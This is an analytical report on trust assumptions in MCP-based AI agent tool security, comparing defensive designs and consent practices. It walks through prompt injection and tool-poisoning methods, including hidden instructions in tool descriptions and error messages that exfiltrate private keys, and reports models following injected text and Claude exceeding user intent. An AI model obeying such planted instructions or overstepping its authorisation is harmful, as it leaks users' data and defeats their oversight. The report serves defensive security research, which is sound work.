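# Trust assumptions in AI agent tool security: when the user and host application can be treated as non-malicious, and what breaks when they cannot

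## Who takes part when an AI agent calls a tool, and what does it mean to trust them?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs, called tools, carry them out. The model itself only produces text. To look up a customer record, send mail or pay a bill, it writes a request in an agreed format, which a tool reads and carries out. Much of an agent's security depends on who can cause a tool to run and whose permissions it runs with.

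The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and released the protocol in November 2024. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, offered support for tool servers on the user's own computer and promised toolkits for remote ones. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation. MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers by then, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP programs were over 97 million that month, according to the Model Context Protocol's blog (2025), and close to half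 a billion in July 2026, according to its release post (2026). Automated build systems download the same kits repeatedly, so these figures are a better measure of activity than of the number of users.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a bookkeeper types into a desktop assistant: find the October invoice for Harlow Ltd and tell me whether they have paid it.

The bookkeeper is the user. The desktop assistant is the host, the application that holds the conversation, calls the model and sends out tool calls. A client inside the host maintains the connection to one tool server; in the Model Context Protocol's architecture, a host runs a separate client for each server. The tool server is the program that offers tools, here `get_invoice`, and carries out the calls. It gets the invoices from the accounting service, which stores them. The operator, perhaps the firm's IT administrator, set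 up the tool server and supplied its credentials.

Before any of this, the client fetched from the server a list of its tools, with a name, a description and a formal list of inputs for each. The host sends this tool list to the model together with the bookkeeper's question. At this point the host holds the bookkeeper's login to the assistant and the key used to bill model calls. It can read the whole conversation and could add to it or rewrite it before the model receives it. If the model runs on another company's computers, that company receives the text too.

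The model proposes a call to `get_invoice` with specific inputs. It holds no credential for the accounting service and has no connection to the tool server, but it controls the content of the call and may copy anything from the conversation into the inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) page *Tools* (2026) allows the model to pick tools on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user the inputs first, because a call can carry private data out. The NSA points out that, according to MCP's documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so the host determines whether the bookkeeper can refuse.

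If the call goes ahead, the client sends a message whose core looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_invoice",
            "arguments": {"customer": "Harlow Ltd", "month": "2026-10"}}}
```

The full message also includes the protocol version, a list of features the client supports and, optionally, the client's name. The client supplies that name itself, and any other program could supply the same one. No standard field identifies the bookkeeper, so the server can identify who is making the request only from a credential sent with the message.

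The server gets the tool name, the inputs and little else. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that the full conversation stays with the host and servers cannot see into one another. This is good for privacy, but it means the server cannot determine from the message above whether the bookkeeper wanted the invoice, whether the model misread the question, or whether no person was involved.

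At the next step, the server runs its code for `get_invoice` and sends its own request to the accounting service, using a different credential that it has stored. Often this credential is for a service account, which belongs to the program and is shared by all its users. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* how the receiving service then decides based only on the server's identity, without seeing the agent or the purpose of the call. A server that keeps a separate credential for each user would also identify the user to the service. Either way, the server can read and alter everything at this step, so it could fetch a different invoice or return a false one.

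The service returns the result to the server, which passes it through the client to the host, and the host adds it to the conversation for the model to read. Each program on the route can read and change the result. Network encryption keeps outsiders from doing so, but it protects the result only between programs, and the NSA notes that MCP has no integrity check of its own on messages. The server sends back the invoice but keeps the accounting credential. The model writes an answer from the invoice, and the bookkeeper sees only that answer unless the host also displays the raw result.

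The text a tool returns can also do harm just because the model reads it. Prompt injection is text, placed by an attacker in material the model reads, that causes the model to follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a supplier might write in an invoice's remarks field that the assistant must forward all unpaid invoices to an outside address. The model receives that remark in the same stream of text as the bookkeeper's question, and it may propose a call that forwards the invoices.

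### Local and remote servers

Where the tool server runs settles a good deal about who can reach it and who holds its credentials.

A local server runs on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has the client start the server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it over the server's standard input and output, one message per line. The server runs with the same privileges as the client, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns, unless someone confines it. Those are usually the user's own permissions, so the server can open any file the bookkeeper can. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says such servers should get credentials from their environment, the set of named values that a process receives when it starts.

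In an example from Smithery, an MCP vendor, the user's GitHub token sits in a configuration file for the Claude desktop application. The application reads the file and starts the server in a container with the token in its environment, and the server presents the token to GitHub. Both the host application and the server therefore handle the token. The user could also copy it from the file and use it to access GitHub directly, so a check inside the server that refused this user would protect very little. This supports the advice from xmcp, a framework for building MCP servers, that a local server can typically skip authentication because the user is "implicitly trusted".

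The advice depends on the channel being private, but some local servers listen on a network port that other processes on the same machine can reach. A web page may also reach them through DNS rebinding, in which an attacker's web address starts to point at the user's own computer. The Model Context Protocol's security guide therefore recommends that local servers use standard input and output, or require a token or otherwise restrict who may connect.

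The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* describes a remote server as a separate process that can handle connections from many clients and receives each message as its own HTTP request. The operator starts the server and chooses its permissions. If the firm's invoice server works this way, the accounting credential stays on the operator's machine, and neither the bookkeeper nor the desktop assistant ever holds it. The assistant instead holds an access token for the tool server and sends it with every request. The rules for issuing and checking that token have their own pitfalls. The path therefore uses two credentials, the token between host and tool server and the accounting credential between tool server and accounting service, and they are not guaranteed to grant the same access.

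The remote tool server also has no single obvious user. Its callers may include the bookkeeper's assistant, the warehouse manager's assistant, and a nightly script that acts for nobody in particular. If the server uses a single service account, their requests look identical to the accounting service, so the tool server must enforce any differences in what each caller may do.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so operators don't have to build that check through the protocol's own scheme. MCP's authorization tutorial strongly recommends using the scheme when a server handles user-specific data, such as mail or documents, or when someone needs to know afterwards who did what. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, but it gives no count.

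### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. People often confuse the two, and HTTP adds to the confusion by labeling status code 401 "Unauthorized", even though a server sends it when the caller has shown no valid credential, which is mostly a failure of authentication. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server returns 401 for a missing, invalid or expired token and 403 ("Forbidden") for a valid token with insufficient permissions.

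In the invoice case, suppose the warehouse manager's assistant calls `get_invoice` with a genuine, current token. Authentication succeeds, so the server knows whom the call is for. To decide whether the warehouse manager may read invoices, the server also needs a record of what each person or program may do with each resource. It can apply this record when it lists its tools, because the Model Context Protocol lets it offer a shorter list to a caller with fewer permissions. It also needs to check the record when a tool is called, since a caller can send the name of a tool that was never on its list.

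The NSA finds that many implementations that authenticate users lack role-based permissions, such as separate permissions for reading a record and deleting it, so anyone who can log in can perform every operation.

Some tools need neither check. A public weather forecast is the same for every caller, so a server that doesn't identify callers loses only the ability to limit heavy use. But a tool's use can change after it is deployed. The NSA gives the example of a weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to process sensitive information about people or assets at a location. Leaving callers unchecked was reasonable for the original use but is wrong for the new one, and the change may not prompt anyone to revisit the decision.

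### Hardy's compiler

A program with more authority than its caller is an old problem, and the standard example does not involve AI. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, stored in a directory named SYSX. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file, and it would write debugging output there. The engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file, (SYSX)STAT. Customers were not supposed to write in SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler itself permission to write in its own directory, called the "home files license".

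The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler worked as intended, the operating system applied its rules correctly, and nobody had broken into anything. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but no way to state which one it was using for a given file. "Confused deputy" now usually means a program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

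Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name would not solve the problem. Banning output to other directories would block users who had good reason to write there. Banning SYSX would block anyone with legitimate access to it, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. Banning only (SYSX)BILL would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The engineers did add a system call that let a program "switch hats" to specify whose authority it was using, but they soon had applications that needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file cannot provide a capability for it.

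The invoice server is much like Hardy's compiler. Its service account corresponds to the home files license, and the customer name in the call corresponds to the file name. If the warehouse manager asks for a payroll record and the service account can read payroll, the accounting service will supply it. Unlike the compiler, which also had its user's authority and could have used that instead, a tool server that has only a service account and receives no credential for the user can act only with the service account's authority.

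MCP's own security guide uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack on proxy servers, which has the structure Hardy described but is specific to web logins. These servers pass calls on to another company's service under one fixed identity. After a user consents once, a browser cookie records the consent for that identity. An attacker who registers a new client and gets the user to click a crafted link can then bypass the consent screen and gain access in the user's name.

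Prompt injection works similarly, one step earlier on the path. The supplier who writes instructions into an invoice has no right to read the firm's other invoices. But the host has the bookkeeper's access, and it uses that access for the supplier when it carries out the model's proposal.

### What "trusted" means

Tymshare's operating system relied on an unwritten assumption that the compiler would write in SYSX only for its own purposes. A threat model records such assumptions. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both attack and defence. A usable threat model for agent tools specifies who may attack, what they can do, what needs protection and who is assumed to be honest.

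That last group are the trusted parties. In a threat model, calling the host trusted means only that the analysis does not consider attacks by the host. The word can mislead because people usually have to earn trust, whereas a trusted host may never have been examined. If the host does attack, the analysis does not cover what happens, and any protection that relied on the host's honesty may be gone.

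The same tool can need different threat models depending on where it runs. When a freelancer runs `get_invoice` as a local server with their own accounting password, the records to protect are the freelancer's. The possible attackers are suppliers who write hostile text into invoices and anyone who might have tampered with the server's code. Assuming the freelancer is honest adds almost no risk, since a dishonest freelancer could log in to the accounting service and do the same damage by hand. If a company runs the same code on a server where two hundred employees share one service account, the records belong to many people. An employee who requests records they shouldn't see is then also an attacker, one the freelancer's threat model would leave out.

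Trust can also be partial. The firm may trust the bookkeeper to read invoices but not to approve payments. The NSA recommends placing agents, plugins, models and end users in separate trust zones, each with its own assumptions and controls, rather than putting one boundary around all of them.

An analyst who trusts a host such as the desktop assistant usually means that the vendor wrote its code in good faith and nobody has tampered with it. This can be true even while the model inside is following a supplier's hidden instructions. Such a host is steered. In a compromised host, an attacker controls the code, the memory or the stored credentials. A steered host can still show the bookkeeper an accurate confirmation prompt and wait for the answer, whereas a compromised one can skip the prompt or display a false one. The tool server may receive the same `tools/call` message in both cases.

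## What do designs assume when they call the user and the host trusted?

Papers on agent tool security often describe the user and the host in only a sentence or two each. A "trusted host" can mean one that simply isn't the attacker or one that checks every call against a policy. Five designs from 2025 and 2026 show how much the meaning varies.

### Designs that distrust the tool server

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates an attack called implicit tool poisoning. The attacker publishes a tool server, and a user's host connects to it and to an honest one. The host loads the attacker's tool description into the model's prompt alongside the others. Hidden instructions in that description cause the model to call a powerful tool on the honest server when the user asks for something harmless, such as reading a file. The call might overwrite the user's private login key. The attacker's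 own tool never runs. The attacker can't see the user's requests or the inside of the model, but can look up which tools the honest server offers and choose one to target.

In this threat model, the users are honest and do not collude with the attacker, the host is trusted, and the servers are untrusted. These assumptions strengthen the attack result, because the attack succeeded up to 84.2% of the time, depending on the model, without help from a dishonest user or host. But "trusted" means very little here. Li and colleagues can't be assuming that the host refuses file writes the user didn't ask for, because that would stop the attack.

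*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends against the same family of attacks and calls the host "honest-but-vulnerable", meaning that a poisoned tool description can turn it into a steered host. MindGuard inspects the model's attention, the internal weights that indicate how strongly each part of the input influenced the output. It raises an alarm if a tool the model did not call strongly influenced the call it made. Running this check requires access to those weights, so MindGuard is meant for model vendors and organisations that run open models themselves.

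Wang and colleagues also exclude the case where the malicious tool itself runs, arguing that ordinary permission systems would readily detect it. They therefore assume that the host has a working permission system, in addition to being non-malicious.

The assumption that users are honest also limits what MindGuard can catch. MindGuard defines a normal call as one whose tool and inputs match what the user intended. If the warehouse manager from the invoice example deliberately asks for a payroll record, the call matches the manager's intention, so it counts as normal.

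*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent behaves as intended but can be misled by text in prompts, tool descriptions or results, and that the attacker controls one or more tool servers. AgentBound runs each server in a sandbox, with a manifest that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use, much like the permissions of an Android app. If an invoice server's manifest allows only the accounting service's address, the server cannot open the bookkeeper's login keys, whatever the model has read.

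Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the model's reasoning or its answer. They also accept that access control can't prevent misuse within the policy. If a poisoned description led the model to fetch the wrong customer's invoice, access control wouldn't stop it, because the manifest allows fetching invoices.

### Designs that trust the tools

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) treats the agent itself as untrusted. The agent may be malicious by design, its model may have a backdoor, or the model may misinterpret the request. For example, an agent asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting might delete other events. AC4A intercepts each call and allows it only if the user has granted a permission that covers it, such as permission to read calendar entries for October.

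Sharma and Grossman trust applications to report accurately what permission each operation needs and not to leak data. They also trust the interception framework and the permissions that users grant, though they note that in a company a supervisor or legal department might grant them instead. AC4A keeps the agent within those permissions but doesn't ensure that the agent does the right thing with them.

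This splits what other papers treat as a single host into two parts. The model and the program driving it are untrusted, while the component that checks permissions must be trusted. The split is useful only if the untrusted part cannot alter the component that checks permissions.

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) assumes that tools behave correctly. The thesis's design, SAMOS, enforces rules outside the host, in a separate program called a gateway that every tool call passes through. A developer or administrator labels each tool by whether it reads or writes confidential data, and the gateway tracks what each session has accessed.

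Ntousakis tests the idea on a known attack. A stranger posts an issue in a public GitHub repository, with instructions to copy information from the owner's private repositories. When the owner asks the assistant to deal with open issues, the model reads the instructions and follows them. The gateway blocks the call that would open a private repository because the session has already read public material, so the block works even though the model is entirely under the stranger's influence.

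The gateway protects only the calls that reach it, so the user has to list it in the host's configuration file in place of the real servers. A user who lists the GitHub server directly gets no protection. Ntousakis also says that tools can be malicious, and recommends running each with the fewest permissions it needs. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the assumption that tools are trusted, since a gateway can't see what a server does with data after receiving it.

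### Four claims about the host and three about the user

Calling the host trusted combines at least four assumptions that can fail separately. The host must relay messages faithfully, so that the model receives what the user typed, the server receives the call the model proposed, and nobody alters the result on the way back. It must enforce policy by refusing forbidden calls and waiting for approval where its rules require it. It must keep credentials safe from other programs and people. It must also show the user accurate information, so that the prompt on the screen matches the call the host will send.

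An assistant that stores tokens in a file that other users of the computer can read fails to protect credentials, though it may be fine in every other respect. A host can also display each call accurately and send it without waiting for the user's answer. That host is truthful but does not enforce the user's decision. All four claims can hold even for a steered host if none of its rules forbids the bad call and the user approves it.

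"The user is trusted" covers three more claims: that the user is honest and does not try to misuse the tools, that they are entitled to do everything the tools will do at their request, and that they are attentive enough to read and understand what the host asks them to approve. The warehouse manager would be honest but not entitled if they asked for payroll records without knowing that these were off limits. A payroll clerk who plans to sell salary data is entitled to read it but dishonest, so checking their permission to read it won't stop them. The bookkeeper may be honest and entitled and still click "approve" without reading the request.

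The table shows which of these claims each of the five designs assumes. "Stated" means the design's threat model includes the claim, in these or similar words. "Implied" means the threat model omits the claim, but the design would not work as described if the claim were false. "No" means the attack or defence works whether or not the claim is true.

| Claim | Li and colleagues: MCP-ITP | Wang and colleagues: MindGuard | Bühler and colleagues: AgentBound | Sharma and Grossman: AC4A | Ntousakis: SAMOS |
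|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host relays faithfully | Stated | Stated | Stated | No | Implied |
| Host enforces policy | No | Stated | Implied | Stated | No |
| Host keeps credentials safe | No | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |
| Host shows the truth | No | No | No | Implied | No |
| User is honest | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated | Implied |
| User is entitled | No | No | No | Stated | No |
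| User is attentive | No | No | At setup | When granting permissions | At setup |

The entries in the credential row depend on where each design places its check. Someone with a stolen credential can call the service directly, bypassing MindGuard, AC4A and the SAMOS gateway. AgentBound's sandbox still confines the servers inside it but does not address the theft. The honesty entries for AgentBound and SAMOS are "implied" because a user who controls the configuration can start a server outside AgentBound's sandbox or bypass the SAMOS gateway.

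"No" in the entitlement row means that the design can work as intended while a user obtains records they have no right to see. AC4A is the exception, but only because Sharma and Grossman trust whoever grants the permissions to grant the correct ones. None of the five designs checks whether the user is allowed to do what they ask.

### What MCP asks of hosts and clients

The Model Context Protocol's architecture page assigns the host most of the responsibilities these claims describe. The host controls which connections its clients make, enforces security policies and consent requirements, and handles the user's authorization decisions.

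The principles on the front page of the Model Context Protocol specification require hosts to get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or invoking any tool. Hosts must not send data from a server elsewhere without consent. Users must also understand all data access and operations. A host can display information and wait for a click, but it can't guarantee that the user understands it, so this last principle depends on an attentive user.

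The consent principles are written with a lower-case "must", and the same page follows a convention from internet standards in which words like "MUST" and "SHOULD" have their formal meaning only in capitals. A host that calls tools without asking therefore breaks a principle of MCP but no formal requirement. The capitals appear only in the advice that follows, which is that implementers SHOULD build robust consent and authorization flows, document the security implications and put access controls in place. In this convention, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason.

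The Model Context Protocol's tools page sets stricter duties for servers than for clients. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients only SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, check results before passing them to the model and log tool use. So a server's developer can't cite the specification as a reason to leave access control to the host.

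Clients MUST treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post suggests that a client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask the user about a destructive one. A dishonest server could then avoid the prompt by labelling a deletion tool "read-only".

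Li and colleagues put their hidden instructions in the tool's free-text description, which is a separate field from its annotations. The capitalised rule covers annotations. The front page extends the caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, but again in lower case. A strict rule for descriptions would be hard to write anyway, since the model has to read them to choose a tool, and a client can't easily prevent what the model reads from influencing it.

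The protocol prescribes no particular form of user interaction, so implementers decide which servers count as trusted, which operations are sensitive, and whether one click covers a single call or several hours of calls. Bühler and colleagues also read the specification as delegating safety to the application and its engineers.

The principles have also changed between versions. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) included controls on sampling, in which a server requests text from the host's model. Users had to approve each request and were supposed to control the prompt and how much of the answer the server could see. The front page of the 2026 version no longer lists these controls or includes sampling among the client features.

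### Syed's draft on mutual reliance

Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes the trust between host and server as mutual. The host trusts the server to keep a tool's effects within their proper scope, and the server assumes that a call's inputs come from an authorized host that has vetted them. Syed writes that both assumptions are "frequently violated in practice".

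Syed concludes that servers must treat all inputs as untrusted, even those from a host they know. The argument is sound, because prompt injection can lead an authorized host to send inputs that nobody has vetted. For example, if the invoice server accepts a web address as input, an attacker's text can make the model supply the address of an internal service that only the server can reach. The server then fetches a page for the attacker, an attack known as server-side request forgery.

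There is less evidence for the word "frequently". Syed cites four public bug reports about request forgery, involving two code repositories, and research by others on attack success rates. Syed's scanner found the flaws in test programs built to contain them, and Syed leaves testing on production servers to future work. This evidence shows that the problem occurs in software people use, but not how often.

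Syed's draft also carries no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit, and the IETF's record lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream. Its stated expiry date was 3 December 2026. One of its rules is already dated. It forbids servers from processing tool calls before an opening handshake finishes, but the July 2026 version of MCP made each request self-contained.

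Syed also claims that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements", which is wrong as written. The authorization page of the version in force in June 2026, dated November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), contains many capitalised requirements. A server that uses the authorization scheme MUST check that an access token was issued for that server and MUST NOT accept any other, and both clients and servers MUST store tokens securely. The tools page of that version already contained the rule about untrusted annotations.

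It would be fair to make the narrower claim that a host and a server can both conform to MCP even if the host never asks the user for consent and the server doesn't know who is calling. The consent principles are not binding, and the token rules don't apply to a developer who leaves out the optional authorization scheme.

### How often people approve what they are asked

MCP's consent principles and its advice to keep a person in the loop both depend on someone reading the prompts. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

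Most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of proposed plans. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but plans may also be wrong more often.

An experiment in the August post avoids this difficulty by using a prompt with a known right answer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

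The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The fall over time may partly reflect differences between people with long sessions and people with short ones. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it was explaining why it had decided to replace manual prompts. Even so, a design that relies on most users to catch a bad call would need a refusal rate several times higher than this one.

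Many users don't see the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. For most of them, the rule was broad enough to permit practically anything, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six reports involved both. The reports can't show how often review works, because people don't report harm that a prompt prevented. They do show why even an attentive user may approve a harmful action, since the prompts display a command but not its effect on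 the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A host can therefore display a command accurately without giving the user enough information to judge it.

Alternatives to constant prompting shift the burden of approving actions elsewhere. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and compared five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by a language model, and offer little transparency about the automated decisions. Since August 2026, new sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code on most individual and team plans have sent risky calls to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block each one. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers were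 also shown.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In a test described in Anthropic's earlier engineering post, it let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark from the user as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" is an instruction to tidy a proposed code change, and doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

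With such a check in place, the design relies on the host's policy enforcement instead of the user's attention. The other claims about the user remain. Anthropic's threat model lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. A malicious user is not among them, and the classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of what is authorised. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. But nothing in this design prevents the user from leaving automatic mode or typing the command by hand on their own computer.

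## Why do designs guard against tools rather than hosts, and when is that sound?

Designs that treat tool servers as the attacker usually do not defend against a malicious host or user. Four arguments support this choice. First, users pick one host but connect it to many tools from strangers. Second, text from those tools enters the model's context (everything the model reads before it answers) and can change what the model does. Third, a host on the user's own computer already has the user's authority. Fourth, a defence must run in some component that is honest. The first two arguments show that tools are dangerous, and good evidence supports this. The last two are reasons to trust the host, but they hold only in some deployments.

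### One host, many tools from strangers

A person may use the same desktop assistant for a year and connect it to a dozen tool servers. The assistant usually comes from a company with a reputation to protect, but anyone can publish a server. In mid-2025, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, the catalogues where users find them (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025).

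Connecting two systems used to require an engineer who read the specifications and reviewed the security, but *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that MCP lets end users do it themselves. The official MCP registry requires only that publishers prove they own a code repository or a web domain, with no code review or malware scan. When the paper was written, Slack had no official server, but anyone could install an unofficial package called `slack-mcp-server` with one command. The paper also cites an unofficial server for the mail service Postmark that secretly copied every email to attackers.

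Someone else can also take over a server whose author was honest. Li and Gao found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, so anyone could register the account name and publish a new server there. In another 304 cases, the owner had renamed the account, so an attacker could claim the old name and receive its visitors. Nine of 5,659 published configuration examples contained a GitHub token, and five of those tokens still worked.

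Li and Gao's scanner found exploitable flaws in 833 servers but suspicious tool descriptions in only 18. Openly malicious descriptions therefore seem to have been rare at the time, though a scanner misses whatever it doesn't recognise. Carelessly written servers and abandoned accounts were much more common.

All of this describes the user's position. The operator of a remote payroll server runs one tool and serves any number of hosts that they didn't choose and can't inspect, so by the same reasoning they should guard against hosts.

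### What tool text does to a model

One of Li and Gao's test tools, `add`, adds two numbers but also takes a third input called `sidenote`. Its description includes an instruction for the model to read the user's private login key and put it in that input. When the user asks for a sum, the model first gets the key by calling the host's own file reader. It then calls `add` with the key in `sidenote`, which sends the key to the attacker's server. Each call is well-formed, and the attack requires no malicious code on the user's machine.

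In a second version, the tool's description is harmless, but the tool is designed to fail and return an error message that lists a required input as missing. The model then tries to supply that input.

Li and Gao tested both versions on four hosts: the coding tools Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. The attacks had three goals: misusing the host's built-in tools, extracting the conversation and other contents of the model's prompt, and misusing tools that servers provide. They ran each combination five times. The table entries show the number of successes out of 15 across the three goals, first for poisoned descriptions and then for poisoned error messages. Claude Desktop runs only one of the three models.

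| Host | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 and 10 | 13 and 14 | 15 and 13 |
| Windsurf | 4 and 8 | 13 and 15 | 14 and 15 |
| Cline | 7 and 13 | 14 and 15 | 15 and 15 |
| Claude Desktop | – | 11 and 14 | – |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of host, because the hosts checked very little. Claude Desktop was the only host that sometimes blocked a call, and in a related test it sometimes displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro could recognise that the instructions were abnormal and still follow them. Li and Gao ran each combination five times, and they present the results as proof that the attacks are feasible, without claiming a general success rate. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

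Poisoned error messages worked more often than poisoned descriptions, in 132 of 150 runs compared with 113. Reviewing a tool once, at installation, is therefore not enough, because new results arrive with every call. Defences have to cover all the text that comes through a tool, even when the server is honest. An honest server can still return hostile text that somebody else wrote, like the supplier's remark in the invoice.

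The same experiments revealed a fault in a host. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor always called the one listed first, whichever one the model had chosen. Nobody had attacked Cursor, so a host can be non-malicious and still fail to relay the model's calls faithfully. Li and Gao call such hosts "honest-but-flawed".

Li and colleagues, a separate group, measured the attack in which the poisoned tool never runs. Their program, MCP-ITP, uses three language models to write the poisoned description. The first proposes wordings, the second checks whether each one looks malicious, and the third is used as the target to test whether the wording works. The first model then revises the wordings, for up to three rounds.

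Li and colleagues tested the results on 548 cases in 12 settings, each a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. The attack success rate ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and MCP-ITP outperformed handwritten descriptions in every setting. Switching reasoning on raised the success rate to 40.5% against Qwen3-8b, and from 28.8% to 69.9% against the larger Qwen3-32b. Li and colleagues conclude that more capable models can be easier to poison, but their evidence is mixed, since only 45.3% of attacks succeeded against the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning on.

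Detectors missed most of the poisoned tools. One scanner flagged as few as 0.3% of them, and the best reported combination of method and model flagged 31.4%. MCP-ITP was tuned against a detector of its own, but a real attacker could do the same. All the models in this test are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. They do show that a host can't rely on the model, or on a second model reading the descriptions, to detect a poisoned tool.

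### Why a tool's own safety labels don't help

A simpler idea is to have each tool declare how dangerous it is. MCP's annotations do this with four optional hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server leaves the hints out, clients should assume the worst on all four.

A tool author who leaves out the hints should therefore get a confirmation prompt on every call, even if they are honest, and a dishonest author may avoid the prompts by setting false hints. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The MCP blog post on annotations describes the outcome as a compromise, in which every annotation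 is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it.

In practice, according to the same post, most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted. A server the user just installed from a stranger therefore gets the same trust as one the user's employer wrote.

Even accurate labels are limited because each describes only one tool. A tool that searches email is fairly safe on its own. It becomes dangerous in a session that also includes tools for reading web pages and sending messages, because a hostile page can contain instructions for the model to find private mail and send it out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". The post recommends using annotations for convenience and relying on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees.

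### When the host already has the user's authority

The case for trusting the host is strongest on a single user's computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* says the official SDKs do not protect a client and a local server from each other when they communicate through standard input and output. A malicious client already controls the server process it started, and a malicious server can already run arbitrary code.

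A password check inside a local notes server would therefore do little to stop a malicious host, which could simply open the notes file.

This reasoning depends on where the server runs and what it can reach. The policy treats flaws that an attacker can exploit over a remote connection as vulnerabilities, and it makes anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges responsible for enforcing that separation. A company that puts a powerful shared credential in a local server's configuration gives it to every employee who has that server. Assuming that employees are honest doesn't remove this exposure, so the company should keep the credential off their machines.

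HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys, so a tool that can query it is unusually powerful. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends running the server only on the local machine to limit Vault's exposure to the public, and the server connects over standard input and output by default. Running it locally reduces the number of callers that can reach the tool without changing what the tool can do.

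A local server also runs with the user's authority, and its author may be a stranger. The Model Context Protocol's security guide therefore requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. Approval doesn't limit what the server can do afterwards, so several designs add a sandbox.

### Where a check can run

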